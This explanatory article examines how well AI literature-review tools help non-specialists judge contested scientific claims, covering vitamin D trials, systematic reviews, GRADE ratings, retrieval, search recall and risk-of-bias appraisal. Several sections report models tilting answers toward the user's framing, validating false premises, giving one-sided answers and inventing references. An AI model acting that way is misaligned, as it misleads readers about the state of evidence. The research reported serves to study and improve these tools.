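# How well AI literature reviews help non-specialists judge scientific claims

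## What a calibrated view of a claim is, and which AI tools offer one

An AI literature review is an answer in which a language model finds, reads and summarises studies that bear on a question. People without training in a field (non-specialists) now ask for such answers on topics such as diet, medicines and schooling. Many of their questions concern contested claims, on which published studies or qualified experts disagree. For these claims, non-specialists need to know how confident to be in an answer, not just whether it is yes or no. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a calibrated forecaster says "70 per cent" about each of a hundred claims, about seventy of them should turn out true. Calibration can't be measured this way for a single claim, so a calibrated view of one means being as confident as the evidence justifies.

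### Four things "the science says" can mean

Many people take vitamin D pills in winter to ward off colds. In *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025) combined 40 trials in which 61,589 people took either vitamin D or a placebo. They compared how many people in each group caught at least one acute respiratory infection, a category that runs from colds to pneumonia. An AI tool could report any of four things about this research.

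An AI tool could report the share of studies that agree. In 28 of the 40 trials, or 70 per cent, a smaller proportion of the vitamin D group fell ill. But the benefit was statistically significant, meaning hard to explain by chance alone, in only six trials, or 15 per cent. Both percentages give a trial of 25 people the same weight as a trial of nearly 16,000. Methodologists call this approach vote counting and mostly advise against it.

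Certainty of evidence is a judgement of how far one can rely on the combined result of all the studies. Here that result is an odds ratio of 0.94. (The odds of falling ill are the number who did divided by the number who did not, and a ratio below 1 favours vitamin D.) In the placebo groups 49.6 per cent fell ill, and an odds ratio of 0.94 would lower that to about 48 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.88 to 1.00, so it just includes 1, which means no effect. Jolliffe and colleagues rated the certainty as moderate. Their 2021 analysis had produced an odds ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99, and therefore a "significant" benefit. The estimate had barely changed by 2025, but someone who heard only "significant" in 2021 and "not significant" in 2025 would think the science had reversed.

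Agreement among experts is a separate matter, and experts disagree about vitamin D. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, suggested in its 2024 guideline that everyone aged 1 to 18 take vitamin D to prevent rickets and potentially lower the risk of respiratory infections. It rated the evidence for this as low-certainty. In the commentary *Vitamin D Supplementation to Prevent Respiratory Infections?*, Fischer (2024), a paediatrician at the Mayo Clinic, doubted that the data warranted such wide use in North America. *Vitamin D for Prevention of Disease* (Dakkak and He, 2026), a summary for family doctors, leans against routine supplements for healthy adults aged 19 to 74.

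The probability that the claim is true depends on what the claim is taken to mean. Suppose a reader had no leaning beforehand and took every trial at face value. A rough calculation from the pooled result then gives about a 97 per cent chance that vitamin D lowers the risk at all, but only about a 30 per cent chance that it spares at least two people in every hundred. A reader who suspects that unfavourable trials are missing should lower both estimates. "Vitamin D prevents colds" could mean either of these, so a percentage in an AI answer is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which one it refers to.

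### How experts review a body of studies

People use the systematic review as the standard for judging AI answers. In *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues describe a systematic review as answering a specific question by collecting the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance. The vitamin D paper is a systematic review, and its steps are easy to follow.

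The reviewers first commit to a question and methods in a written protocol. *Chapter 1* of the same handbook, by Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, treats this as a guard against bias, since people who choose their rules after seeing the results can choose rules that suit them. Jolliffe and colleagues publicly registered a protocol that allowed only double-blind randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the vitamin and neither participants nor researchers know who got it. Each trial's researchers also had to have specified respiratory infection as an outcome before the trial began.

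The next step is the search, which has to reach beyond the well-known journals. Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* reports that 47 per cent of clinical trials stay unpublished, and trials with positive results are more likely to be published, and sooner. A search of published papers alone therefore tends to make a treatment look better than it is. Reviewers call this publication bias, and under Cochrane's standards they should search as widely as possible and contact people who may know of unpublished work. To update their earlier analysis, the vitamin D team searched several databases for studies registered since May 2020, in any language, and asked collaborators about trials the team might have missed. The search produced 1,657 records.

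After removing 757 duplicates, the team checked 900 studies against the criteria and kept six. Screening by rule is meant to stop anyone from dropping a study because its result is awkward. Even so, only three of the six contributed data. The other three had 3,252 participants in total, and their teams declined or did not reply.

At the appraisal step, reviewers judge each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth. Two investigators did this independently, and colleagues replaced them for the six trials in which either had taken part. The reviewers rated the risk as unclear in five trials, mostly because so many participants had dropped out (half of them, in one case). Extraction means collecting the numbers from every study in the same form, which protects against copying errors and dependence on whatever the original researchers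 chose to print. Here the team asked the trial researchers for figures broken down by age and starting vitamin D level.

A meta-analysis pools the results by averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise studies so that a lucky result in a small trial cannot determine the average. In the vitamin D review, the trial of nearly 16,000 people received 13 per cent of the weight, and the trial of 25 people received 0.07 per cent. Last, the reviewers rate how much to rely on the average. Jolliffe and colleagues found that their small trials tended to show more benefit than their large ones. This might be because small trials with disappointing results were never published, or because the trials really differed. The reviewers lowered the rating by one level because of this pattern.

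Systematic reviews take a long time to produce. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, followed 8,137 Cochrane protocols and found that about 72 per cent became reviews, after a median of 25.7 months. Nearly two thirds of the published reviews had never been updated. Some may not need an update because no new studies have appeared, but a reader can't tell that from the date. Reviews outside Cochrane are faster but still take more than a year on average. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017) examined 195 of them and found an average of 67 weeks and five authors per review, with about 3 per cent of the records found ending up in the review. Most questions that occur to a member of the public won't have an up-to-date systematic review.

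### The GRADE ratings

The rating at the end of a systematic review usually follows GRADE, a system used by more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization. Reviewers rate each outcome separately because the same trials may measure deaths well and quality of life badly. The GRADE handbook defines four levels. The last column below gives the wording GRADE recommends for reporting each level, as set out in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of cannabis reviews.

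| Level | How the true effect relates to the estimate | Usual wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that it lies close | "reduces" |
| Moderate | Probably close, possibly substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | May be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | Probably substantially different | "very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what people do without assigning treatments, starts with a low rating because people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't. Reviewers then adjust the rating.

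They can lower it for five reasons, which Cochrane's handbook illustrates. The most obvious is risk of bias. The evidence on the results of slipped-disc surgery after a year or more came from one trial, in which the surgeons judged the outcome themselves and knew who had had the operation. Inconsistency means that results differ widely and nobody can explain why. Evidence is indirect when the studies answer a related but different question, for instance when a reader wants to know about heart patients in general and most of the participants also had diabetes. Imprecision means that there were too few people or events, so the confidence interval is wide. The last reason is suspected publication bias. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they enrolled only 1,432 patients in all and companies were involved in most of them, so studies that found no benefit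 may have gone unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, though they rarely do, and mostly for observational studies. One reason is that the effect may be too large for bias to explain. For example, observational studies put the odds of a head injury with a bicycle helmet at about a third of the odds without one, and Cochrane suggests moderate certainty for that finding. Reviewers may also raise a rating when larger doses go with larger effects, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect but it showed up anyway.

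These ratings take judgment, so two careful reviewers can look at the same borderline problems and one can rate the evidence high while the other rates it moderate. The GRADE handbook accepts this and claims only that the system makes reviewers give their reasons. It also doesn't treat expert opinion as a grade of evidence, because an opinion is an interpretation of evidence and one should ask what that evidence is.

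A GRADE level expresses reviewers' certainty in a target they choose, not the probability that a claim is true. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2* that the target can be that a treatment has any effect, that its effect is large enough to matter to patients, or that it has little or no effect. Their example is steroids for pneumonia, where pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the target is any reduction in deaths, reviewers don't lower the rating, because the interval excludes zero. If the target is a reduction of at least 10 per 1,000, they lower it, because the interval includes smaller reductions. With the same data and a threshold of 5, they don't lower it. Reviewers can also have high certainty that a treatment has little or no effect, and a hurried reader may mistake that "high certainty" rating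 for praise of the treatment.

### How a language model produces a cited answer

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. On its own, it answers from patterns learned in training, without consulting any papers. Because a reference is also text, the model can generate one with plausible authors and a plausible journal for a paper that doesn't exist. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), a post from the research institute that helped build the OpenScholar system, describes general-purpose AI systems as often citing irrelevant work or inventing sources.

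The remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer with citations. Tay, a librarian, describes one such product in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*. Its search matches keywords and also compares meaning, by turning each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A question about "vitamin D" can then find a paper that uses only the word "cholecalciferol". The search yields about 1,500 papers. The system reorders them by relevance and by rough signs of quality (citation count, recency and the journal's reputation), then passes the top 10, 20 or 50 to the model, depending on the mode the user picked.

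AI tools differ in how much of each paper they use. Tay reports that Consensus mostly has full text only for open-access papers and uses titles and abstracts for most of the rest. Ai2 built OpenScholar on 45 million open-access papers, leaving out paywalled work, and it retrieves passages from their full text.

Retrieval largely stops AI tools from inventing references. A developer can check with ordinary code that every cited paper exists in the index. It is harder to check that a paper supports the sentence citing it, and a model can misread a real paper.

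Like a systematic review, the procedure includes a search, a kind of screening and a written synthesis, but the screening works differently. In one run that Tay describes, the system made 20 searches and found 1,047 papers. It discarded duplicates, papers without abstracts and weak matches, which left 573. It then kept the 50 that ranked highest, by a method that Consensus does not disclose, and dropped the other 523 even though they had broken no eligibility rule. Retrieval-augmented generation does not itself require an appraisal of each study, a weighted average or a rating of certainty, though a developer may add these. Otherwise, any weighing of the studies happens as the model writes the paragraph.

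### The tools and their users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most general kind of tool. They may search the web before answering or answer from training alone, and a reader who sees no links should assume the chatbot did not search. AI answers in web search, such as Google's AI Overviews, appear above the ordinary results, so people see them without asking for an AI answer.

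Academic answer engines search research papers. Elicit and Consensus serve students and researchers, OpenScholar is free for anyone to inspect and adapt, and OpenEvidence is marketed to doctors. Deep research agents take longer because they plan a series of searches, read the results, follow up citations and write a long report. OpenAI and Google offer general-purpose agents that browse the web, which is slow. Undermind and the deep mode of Consensus query an index of papers directly, and Tay found that they usually finish in under ten minutes. These kinds of tools increasingly overlap. By late 2025, Consensus was using several agents built on an OpenAI model to plan, search and read.

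Few of these tools make clear which of the four meanings of "the science says" they are reporting. The Consensus Meter reports the share of studies, using a coloured bar to show how many papers answer yes, no, possibly or mixed. The rest write prose, in which "research suggests" can mean any of the four. Any of the tools will give a GRADE rating if asked, but it may not have followed anything like the GRADE procedure to reach it.

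In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, as a tool for summarising the literature. Users soon posted fluent articles it had written that were full of falsehoods and invented references, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. It made up references too, but OpenAI had not presented it as a scientific authority, and it stayed online. Over the next two years developers added search to their models. Google put AI Overviews into its American search results in May 2024, and OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025. *Nature* published a paper on OpenScholar in February 2026. OpenScholar's collection of papers is about the size of Galactica's, and the main difference is that OpenScholar can look the papers up when it answers.

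Use of these tools has grown faster than efforts to measure it. Jung, a computer scientist at Princeton, reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that more than 80 per cent of American physicians use AI systems in their work, and that people have used OpenEvidence hundreds of millions of times. The UBC Wiki's *Consensus* page lists 5 million regular users for Consensus but doesn't date the figure. Figures for the public are poorer because a question about back pain looks to the company like any other chat. Jung describes relatives in South Korea who asked ChatGPT about their back pain instead of seeing a doctor, even though doing so there is easy and cheap.

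Supporters hope for something close to expert synthesis on demand, for patients and policymakers as well as scientists. A large part of their case is that systematic reviews are slow. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system that redid twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, work that its developers estimate at about twelve person-years. In the revised version, however, two people checked the system's output before the pooling. If anything like that speed became generally available, readers would no longer depend on whether a team had happened to review their question in the last five years.

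Critics fear confident errors that lay readers cannot detect. Jung warns of conclusions that look competent but omit key information or contradict the expert reviews. Spotting an omission takes some knowledge of the other evidence, which non-specialists lack. An answer that cited the six significant vitamin D trials but not the other 34 would have genuine references and accurate figures, yet leave its reader far too sure that the pills work.

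## Wording the question and finding the studies

A systematic review needs a question precise enough to determine which studies to include. "Vitamin D prevents colds" doesn't specify whose colds, how much vitamin D or what would count as preventing them. Medical reviewers usually specify four things: the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For the vitamin D claim, the question could be whether healthy adults (population) who take a daily vitamin D supplement (intervention) are less likely than those who take a placebo (comparison) to catch at least one respiratory infection over a winter (outcome).

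Each part of the question rules out some studies. This version excludes trials in children, studies that only measured vitamin D in people's blood, trials that compared a high dose with a low one, and trials that recorded only how long colds lasted. A reader interested in children or in shorter colds would need different studies. If someone types in the vague claim, the AI tool has to fill in these details, and its answer may not show how it did so.

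### Leading questions

A PICO question also gives no hint of the answer the reader expects, whereas everyday searches often do. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they would type into Google to learn about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34 per cent of the search terms leaned towards one answer, and the direction correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.24) with what the person already believed. The correlation was stronger (0.34) when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of them said they had picked their search term to confirm a belief, so most of the bias seems unintentional.

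Leung and Urminsky tested whether the lean in ChatGPT's responses affects readers' beliefs. They randomly assigned 774 people to read its response to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Although the responses acknowledged the other side, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates. With a gap of that size, roughly 69 per cent of one group would lie above the other group's average.

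That experiment used GPT-3.5, now several generations old. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models and gave each the same clinical trial abstracts, so the models didn't have to search for studies. They paired questions such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", and another model judged whether each answer reported the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. The verdicts matched 72.0 per cent of the time across the two wordings, and only 76.2 per cent of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Most of the disagreement therefore came from chance variation between answers, and the wording added about four percentage points. The gap grew to nearly eight points in four-message conversations where the user kept pressing one view.

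Mistaken beliefs in the question can do more damage. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) found that unsafe answers were nearly three times as common when the question assumed something the evidence contradicts. It also found fewer unsafe answers in longer conversations. Yun and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the two studies measured different things.

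A wrong guess in the question can also affect what a tool finds when it does its own searching. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of fictional documents and had agents look up facts in them, such as who wrote an invented work. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong name, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models. Documents supporting the right answer appeared in far fewer of these models' runs. One likely reason is that Luna tended to include the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool matched keywords.

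The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Three models from other families or tiers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5) retrieved the contrary documents as often as before but gave more wrong answers. Instructing the agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary documents under the same instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These documents were typically under 20 words long and every question had one right answer, so the effects may differ in size in real literature.

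Commercial tools show a similar lean. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put leading debate questions to deep research agents and counted an answer as one-sided if it contained no statement for one of the sides. One-sided answers made up 54.7 per cent of those from GPT-5's deep research mode, 63.1 per cent of YouChat's and 94.8 per cent of Copilot's. A one-sided answer may be right if the evidence is lopsided, but on a contested claim it hides disagreement that the reader needs to know about.

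Readers can avoid some of this by asking, as Yun and colleagues asked their judging model, whether the outcome is higher, lower or the same with the treatment compared with a placebo or standard care. This form of question is close to PICO and doesn't favour any answer. But good habits may not be enough. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches helped little, and that changing the search tool to return broader results worked better.

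### Keywords, meanings and repeated searches

A keyword search returns the papers that contain the words in the query. Librarians write long Boolean queries, which join synonyms with OR and link different ideas with AND. A paper either matches or it doesn't, and anyone who runs the same query on the same database should get the same list. Meaning-based search ranks papers by how similar they are to the question. The ranking has no natural point where the relevant papers stop, so the tool needs a cut-off.

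Skills don't always carry over between Boolean and plain-language searches. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit with completed systematic reviews about glaucoma. (PRISMA is a standard for reporting such reviews.) A plain-language query in Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies in one review, while a Boolean query on the same topic found none.

Tay argued in *Undermind.ai* (2024) that most academic search engines give up thoroughness for speed. Agents can be more thorough because they use what they have read to choose the next query. However, Tay writes in *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (2026) that the early academic agents Undermind, Consensus Deep Search and Ai2's Asta followed a fixed sequence of steps written by their developers. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search*, he calls the agency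 of such tools "largely an illusion" and says they struggle with tasks that don't fit the sequence.

Agents that choose what to read have a different problem, since what they read first can influence everything after it. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the documents on the first page of results. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. This suggests that the problem comes from having to choose what to open, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

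Asking several tools the same question is only a partial safeguard against missing studies, because the tools can depend on the same index. Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, according to slides from the EPPI Centre, a London research group that specialises in evidence synthesis. If a study is missing from Semantic Scholar, all three tools may miss it.

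### Papers the tools cannot open

The index a tool searches may hold only part of each paper. According to a 2025 review notice from Library Learning Space, Elicit, Scite Assistant and Undermind search only titles and abstracts. Such a search would probably miss, for example, a trial of vitamin D for bone strength that also recorded colds but mentioned them only in a table. That trial might be one of the more trustworthy ones on colds, because nobody had a reason to publish it for its result on them.

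Agents that browse the web run into paywalls, and some publishers' sites block automated visitors from pages a person could open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tried to download the sources that AI products listed, but about 15 per cent of the links failed because of a paywall or an unavailable page.

An agent can cite a paper it could not open, since the abstract is usually free. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) checked the papers that seven deep research agents had cited on a question about heart muscle. Of the cited papers that existed, 37 per cent were closed to the public. For Edison, an agent built for scientific literature, 91 per cent were open. Citations to closed papers may rest on the abstract alone, and an agent that sticks to open papers may leave out important closed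 ones.

### How much the tools find

A search's recall is the share of all relevant papers that it found, and its precision is the share of the papers it returned that were relevant. To measure either, researchers need a list of the relevant papers, which they usually take from an expert review.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, took theirs from 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, which together cite 3,815 papers. They gave seven deep research agents the topic of each survey and asked for the key papers. The best was OpenAI's agent built on its o3 model, which found 20.9 per cent of the papers the experts had cited. Gemini found 15.2 per cent and Perplexity 6.6 per cent. These runs date from late 2025, and the researchers later tested three newer agents:

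| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35.4 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.2 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.4 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

The newer agents listed two to five times as many papers but found few more of the right ones. Paywalls can't explain much of the shortfall, because most research on language models is free to read.

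The test is harsh, though. The surveys cite 53 papers each on average, so an agent that lists 35 can't score above about 67 per cent. Experts also choose among relevant papers partly by taste, so a paper they left out may still be relevant. The instructions for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao also allowed only papers available on the preprint server arXiv. Removing that rule may partly explain why Qwen rose from 4.4 per cent in the original test to 25.1 per cent in the second.

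A narrower question gave better results. Romanov and colleagues used a 2006 review with a table of measurements from 19 original studies, showing how strongly calcium binds to cardiac troponin C, a protein that helps heart muscle contract. They asked seven agents for up to 20 relevant papers published before 2005, enough to include all 19 studies, and ran each agent five times. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, averaging 53.7 per cent of the studies, or about ten. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9 per cent and Edison 29.5 per cent.

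Elicit's results vary widely when compared with finished systematic reviews. In the four glaucoma reviews, it found 15 of 30 studies, 2 of 32, 6 of 14 and 3 of 30, or about a quarter overall. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* is more favourable, based on four other reviews. Elicit's precision was high, and for each review it found eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. The paper still concludes that Elicit might not be ready to replace traditional searching. Expert lists are also incomplete, as the missed studies show, so recall measured against them is only approximate.

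A search with low recall can still lead to the right answer. A reader who wants to know whether vitamin D prevents colds could learn a good deal from the five largest trials. Missing studies make the answer less precise, but they bias it only if their results tend to differ from those of the studies found.

### Different studies on different days

The same agent with the same instructions can return quite different papers from one run to the next. In the troponin test, Claude Opus 4.8 found between 7 and 14 of the 19 studies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7. GPT-5.5 varied less but found fewer than Opus on average. When Zhang and colleagues ran their searches three times, the o3 agent's recall averaged 17.8 per cent, so the headline figure of 20.9 per cent came from a better-than-average run.

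In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) found the same instability in 16 test runs with four widely available tools. Plain-language requests often returned too few papers, and the results overlapped little with a list that librarians had built. Boolean queries produced more records that could be traced, but the set of papers still changed between runs. Checking that each paper is real therefore does little to show whether the same search would find those papers again.

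Running a search twice should help. If an agent had a 54 per cent chance of finding each study, and its misses in the two runs were independent, the runs together would find about 79 per cent of the studies. The real gain is probably smaller, because a study that is hard to find in one run tends to be hard to find in the next. Because a single run can miss many studies, an AI answer that reports "no studies" on some point after one run is weak evidence that none exist.

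### How an answer with correct citations can mislead

Suppose ten equally good studies bear on a claim, five for it and five against. If each supporting study scores +1 and each opposing study −1, the average is 0. If a leading question gives an agent a 0.8 chance of reading each supporting study and a 0.2 chance of reading each opposing one, it will read, on average, four supporting studies and one opposing study. Their average score is (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.6, which looks like solid support. The agent could cite and summarise all five studies perfectly, and a reader who opened every link would find nothing wrong.

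Anyone who knew the two probabilities could correct the tilt by weighting each study by the inverse of its chance of being read. Each supporting study then counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 studies, and each opposing study as 1 / 0.2 = 5. The weighted totals are 4 × 1.25 = 5 in favour and 1 × 5 = 5 against, so the balance over the ten studies is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0. Pollsters do the same when they give extra weight to groups who rarely answer surveys.

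The correction works on average but can fail badly in a single run. In about a third of runs, the agent would read no opposing study, so there would be nothing to weight more heavily. In about a fifth, it would read two, and with four supporting studies the corrected balance would be (5 − 10) / 10 = −0.5, which is wrong in the other direction.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, turned this idea into a way of auditing agents, which they call Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). They fix a pool of N documents in advance and give each one a score from −1 to +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The quantity they want is the average score of the whole pool. Before the search starts, a statistical model predicts every document's score. When the agent reads a document, the researchers can see how far off the prediction was, and they use these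 errors to correct the average prediction:

estimate = m + (1/K) × the sum, over the rounds searched, of (Y − y) / (N × p × s)

Here m is the average prediction for the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. For the document read in a given round, Y is its actual score, y its predicted score and p the chance that the agent would pick it. The chance that the search would reach that round is s, which matters because an agent may stop early once it has found what it expected. Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, even with poor predictions, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct, every document has some chance of being picked and every round some chance of taking place.

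Short searches make this estimate unstable, as in the toy case, so CESS applies only about half of the correction. If the agent has no chance of reaching some documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single number, because no weighting can recover what those documents contain. With 30 per cent of the pool out of reach, the range would be 0.6 wide on a scale from −1 to +1.

The main test used 200 questions from a collection of medical systematic reviews. Two language models searched the same documents several times, with supporting studies ranked first in some runs and opposing studies first in others. Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS cut the average error by 9.2 per cent, from 0.174 to 0.158. The change caused by reversing the ranking fell by 39.4 per cent. In a second test, on 36 debate-style tasks with the public agent Open Deep Research, the corresponding reductions were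 60.1 and 87.2 per cent. Pairs of runs in this test began with the same query but saw the documents in different orders, and by the fourth round 64 per cent of the pairs were sending different queries.

The improvement with the public agent came mostly from the advance predictions. Without anything the agent read, these predictions had an average error of 0.240, compared with 0.229 for CESS and 0.573 for the plain average. On the medical questions, applying the full correction gave a slightly larger error than making no correction. Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simpler way of steadying the estimate, at equal accuracy. CESS depended less on the ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. The experiments provide stronger evidence that ranking can skew what an agent reads than that CESS can reliably correct the skew.

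CESS also estimates the average of a chosen pool of documents, which can differ from the truth. The tests gave every document equal weight regardless of quality, although the method allows other weights. Members of the public can't apply it because it needs a record of each document's chance of selection, which the researchers obtained by replacing the public agent's search tool with their own.

### What a reader can see of a search

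A reader can see which papers an answer cites and when they came out. Many agents also show their queries and the pages they open, so a reader can notice a one-sided search, such as one where every query contains the word "benefits". Elicit shows the reasons for including or excluding each study it screens. A long list of sources is a poor sign of thoroughness. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that some products list many links that their answers never cite.

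An AI tool's answer usually doesn't show which papers fell just below the cut-off, whether the tool read a whole paper or only its abstract, or what another run would have found. It also doesn't show which studies the search missed, so a reader can find them only by comparing the answer with another list, such as the references of a systematic review or the results of a second search worded the opposite way.

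## Judging the quality of each study

The studies a review finds can be wrong, so systematic reviewers rate the risk of bias in each trial, often with a Cochrane checklist called RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) lists the checklist's five parts: how participants got into their groups, whether participants received the intended treatment, how much outcome data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether the researchers reported results selectively. Reviewers rate each part, and the trial as a whole, as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

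For the first part of RoB 2, *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* suggests checking that allocation was random, that it was concealed (nobody could foresee the next assignment) and that the groups were similar at the start. RoB 2 has no dedicated part for sample size, funding or fit to the reader's question, so experts consider them separately.

### How flaws shift a result

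In a hypothetical trial where vitamin D has no effect on colds, 100 people take it and 100 take a placebo. Parents of young children have a 70 per cent chance of catching a cold over the winter, and everyone else has a 45 per cent chance. With 20 parents in each group, about 50 people in each should catch a cold.

Now suppose the nurse who enrols people can see the next assignment and steers parents towards the placebo, so that 30 parents end up there and only 10 in the vitamin D group. The expected number of colds becomes 52.5 on placebo and 47.5 on vitamin D. Suppose too that the trial isn't blinded, so people know what they are taking, and those on vitamin D dismiss a tenth of their colds as nothing much. Their total falls to about 43. Then ten of the people who reported colds on vitamin D lose faith in it and stop replying. That leaves about 33 colds among 90 people, or 36 per cent, against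 52.5 per cent on placebo. The difference is statistically significant, and the odds ratio is about 0.52, a far larger benefit than the 0.94 from the real trials.

Selective reporting alone can make a useless pill look effective. If researchers measure five unrelated outcomes and report whichever looks best, the pill has about a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Flaws can also hide a real benefit, for instance if people in the placebo group of a vitamin D trial buy their own vitamin D.

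In a trial this small, chance alone often produces a gap of several points, and occasionally one of 14 or more. A bigger trial reduces the role of chance but leaves the bias in place. With 10,000 people per group and the same three flaws, the gap would still be about 16 points, and the narrow confidence interval would make it look more trustworthy. A company that pays for a trial may choose a comparison that makes its product look good or leave a disappointing result unpublished, so company funding is a reason to check the other items more carefully. Even a flawless trial in care-home residents with severe vitamin D deficiency would be of little use to a healthy 30-year-old.

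### Rating the risk of bias

Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues tested five models on three checklists in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024). Two of the checklists apply to systematic reviews, and the third rates how closely a trial resembles everyday practice. They measured accuracy as agreement with the consensus of two human raters.

| Checklist | One human | Best single model | Human and model, where they agreed | Items they disagreed on |
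|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of reviews (PRISMA) | 89% | 70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| Methods of reviews (AMSTAR) | 89% | 74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| Closeness to practice (PRECIS-2) | 75% | 55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

Pairs of a human and a model did better than either alone, but partly because their scores leave out the items they disagreed on, which would go to a second human. The single human also had an advantage because they had helped set the consensus. The best models in this test, such as Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

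Later studies of risk of bias often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 60 per cent of trials and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by four models from spring 2025 with published expert ratings of 200 trials. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on Cochrane's older checklist and from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2.

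Those RoB 2 figures are low, but agreement between trained humans is typically only 0.15 to 0.20. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* also found significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of three experienced reviewers. A model that disagrees with the published rating may therefore be wrong, or it may have made a judgement that another expert would share.

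Gandhi and colleagues compared ratings of 50 trials by OpenAI's o3, the original reviewers and a second human panel. o3 rated 34 per cent of the trials high-risk, the panel 22 per cent and the original reviewers 12 per cent. Although o3 flagged the most trials, it flagged only 5 of the 11 that the panel considered high-risk. The panel gave lower ratings to the other 12 trials that o3 flagged.

Models have trouble with information missing from the paper. To check for selective reporting, an assessor needs the trial's protocol, written before the results came in. Nyrhi and colleagues found that their models failed to retrieve public protocols even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), which used a reporting standard for trials, found that models were good at confirming what a paper reported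 but could not reliably detect what it had left out.

A non-specialist may judge a study's quality no better than AI does. *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two second-year medical students on 12 trials and found no clear difference in the quality of their appraisals, though so small a study could easily have missed one. The reason behind a rating is more useful to a reader than the rating itself, because anyone can check a reason such as "half the participants dropped out" in the paper.

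### Finding errors that someone planted

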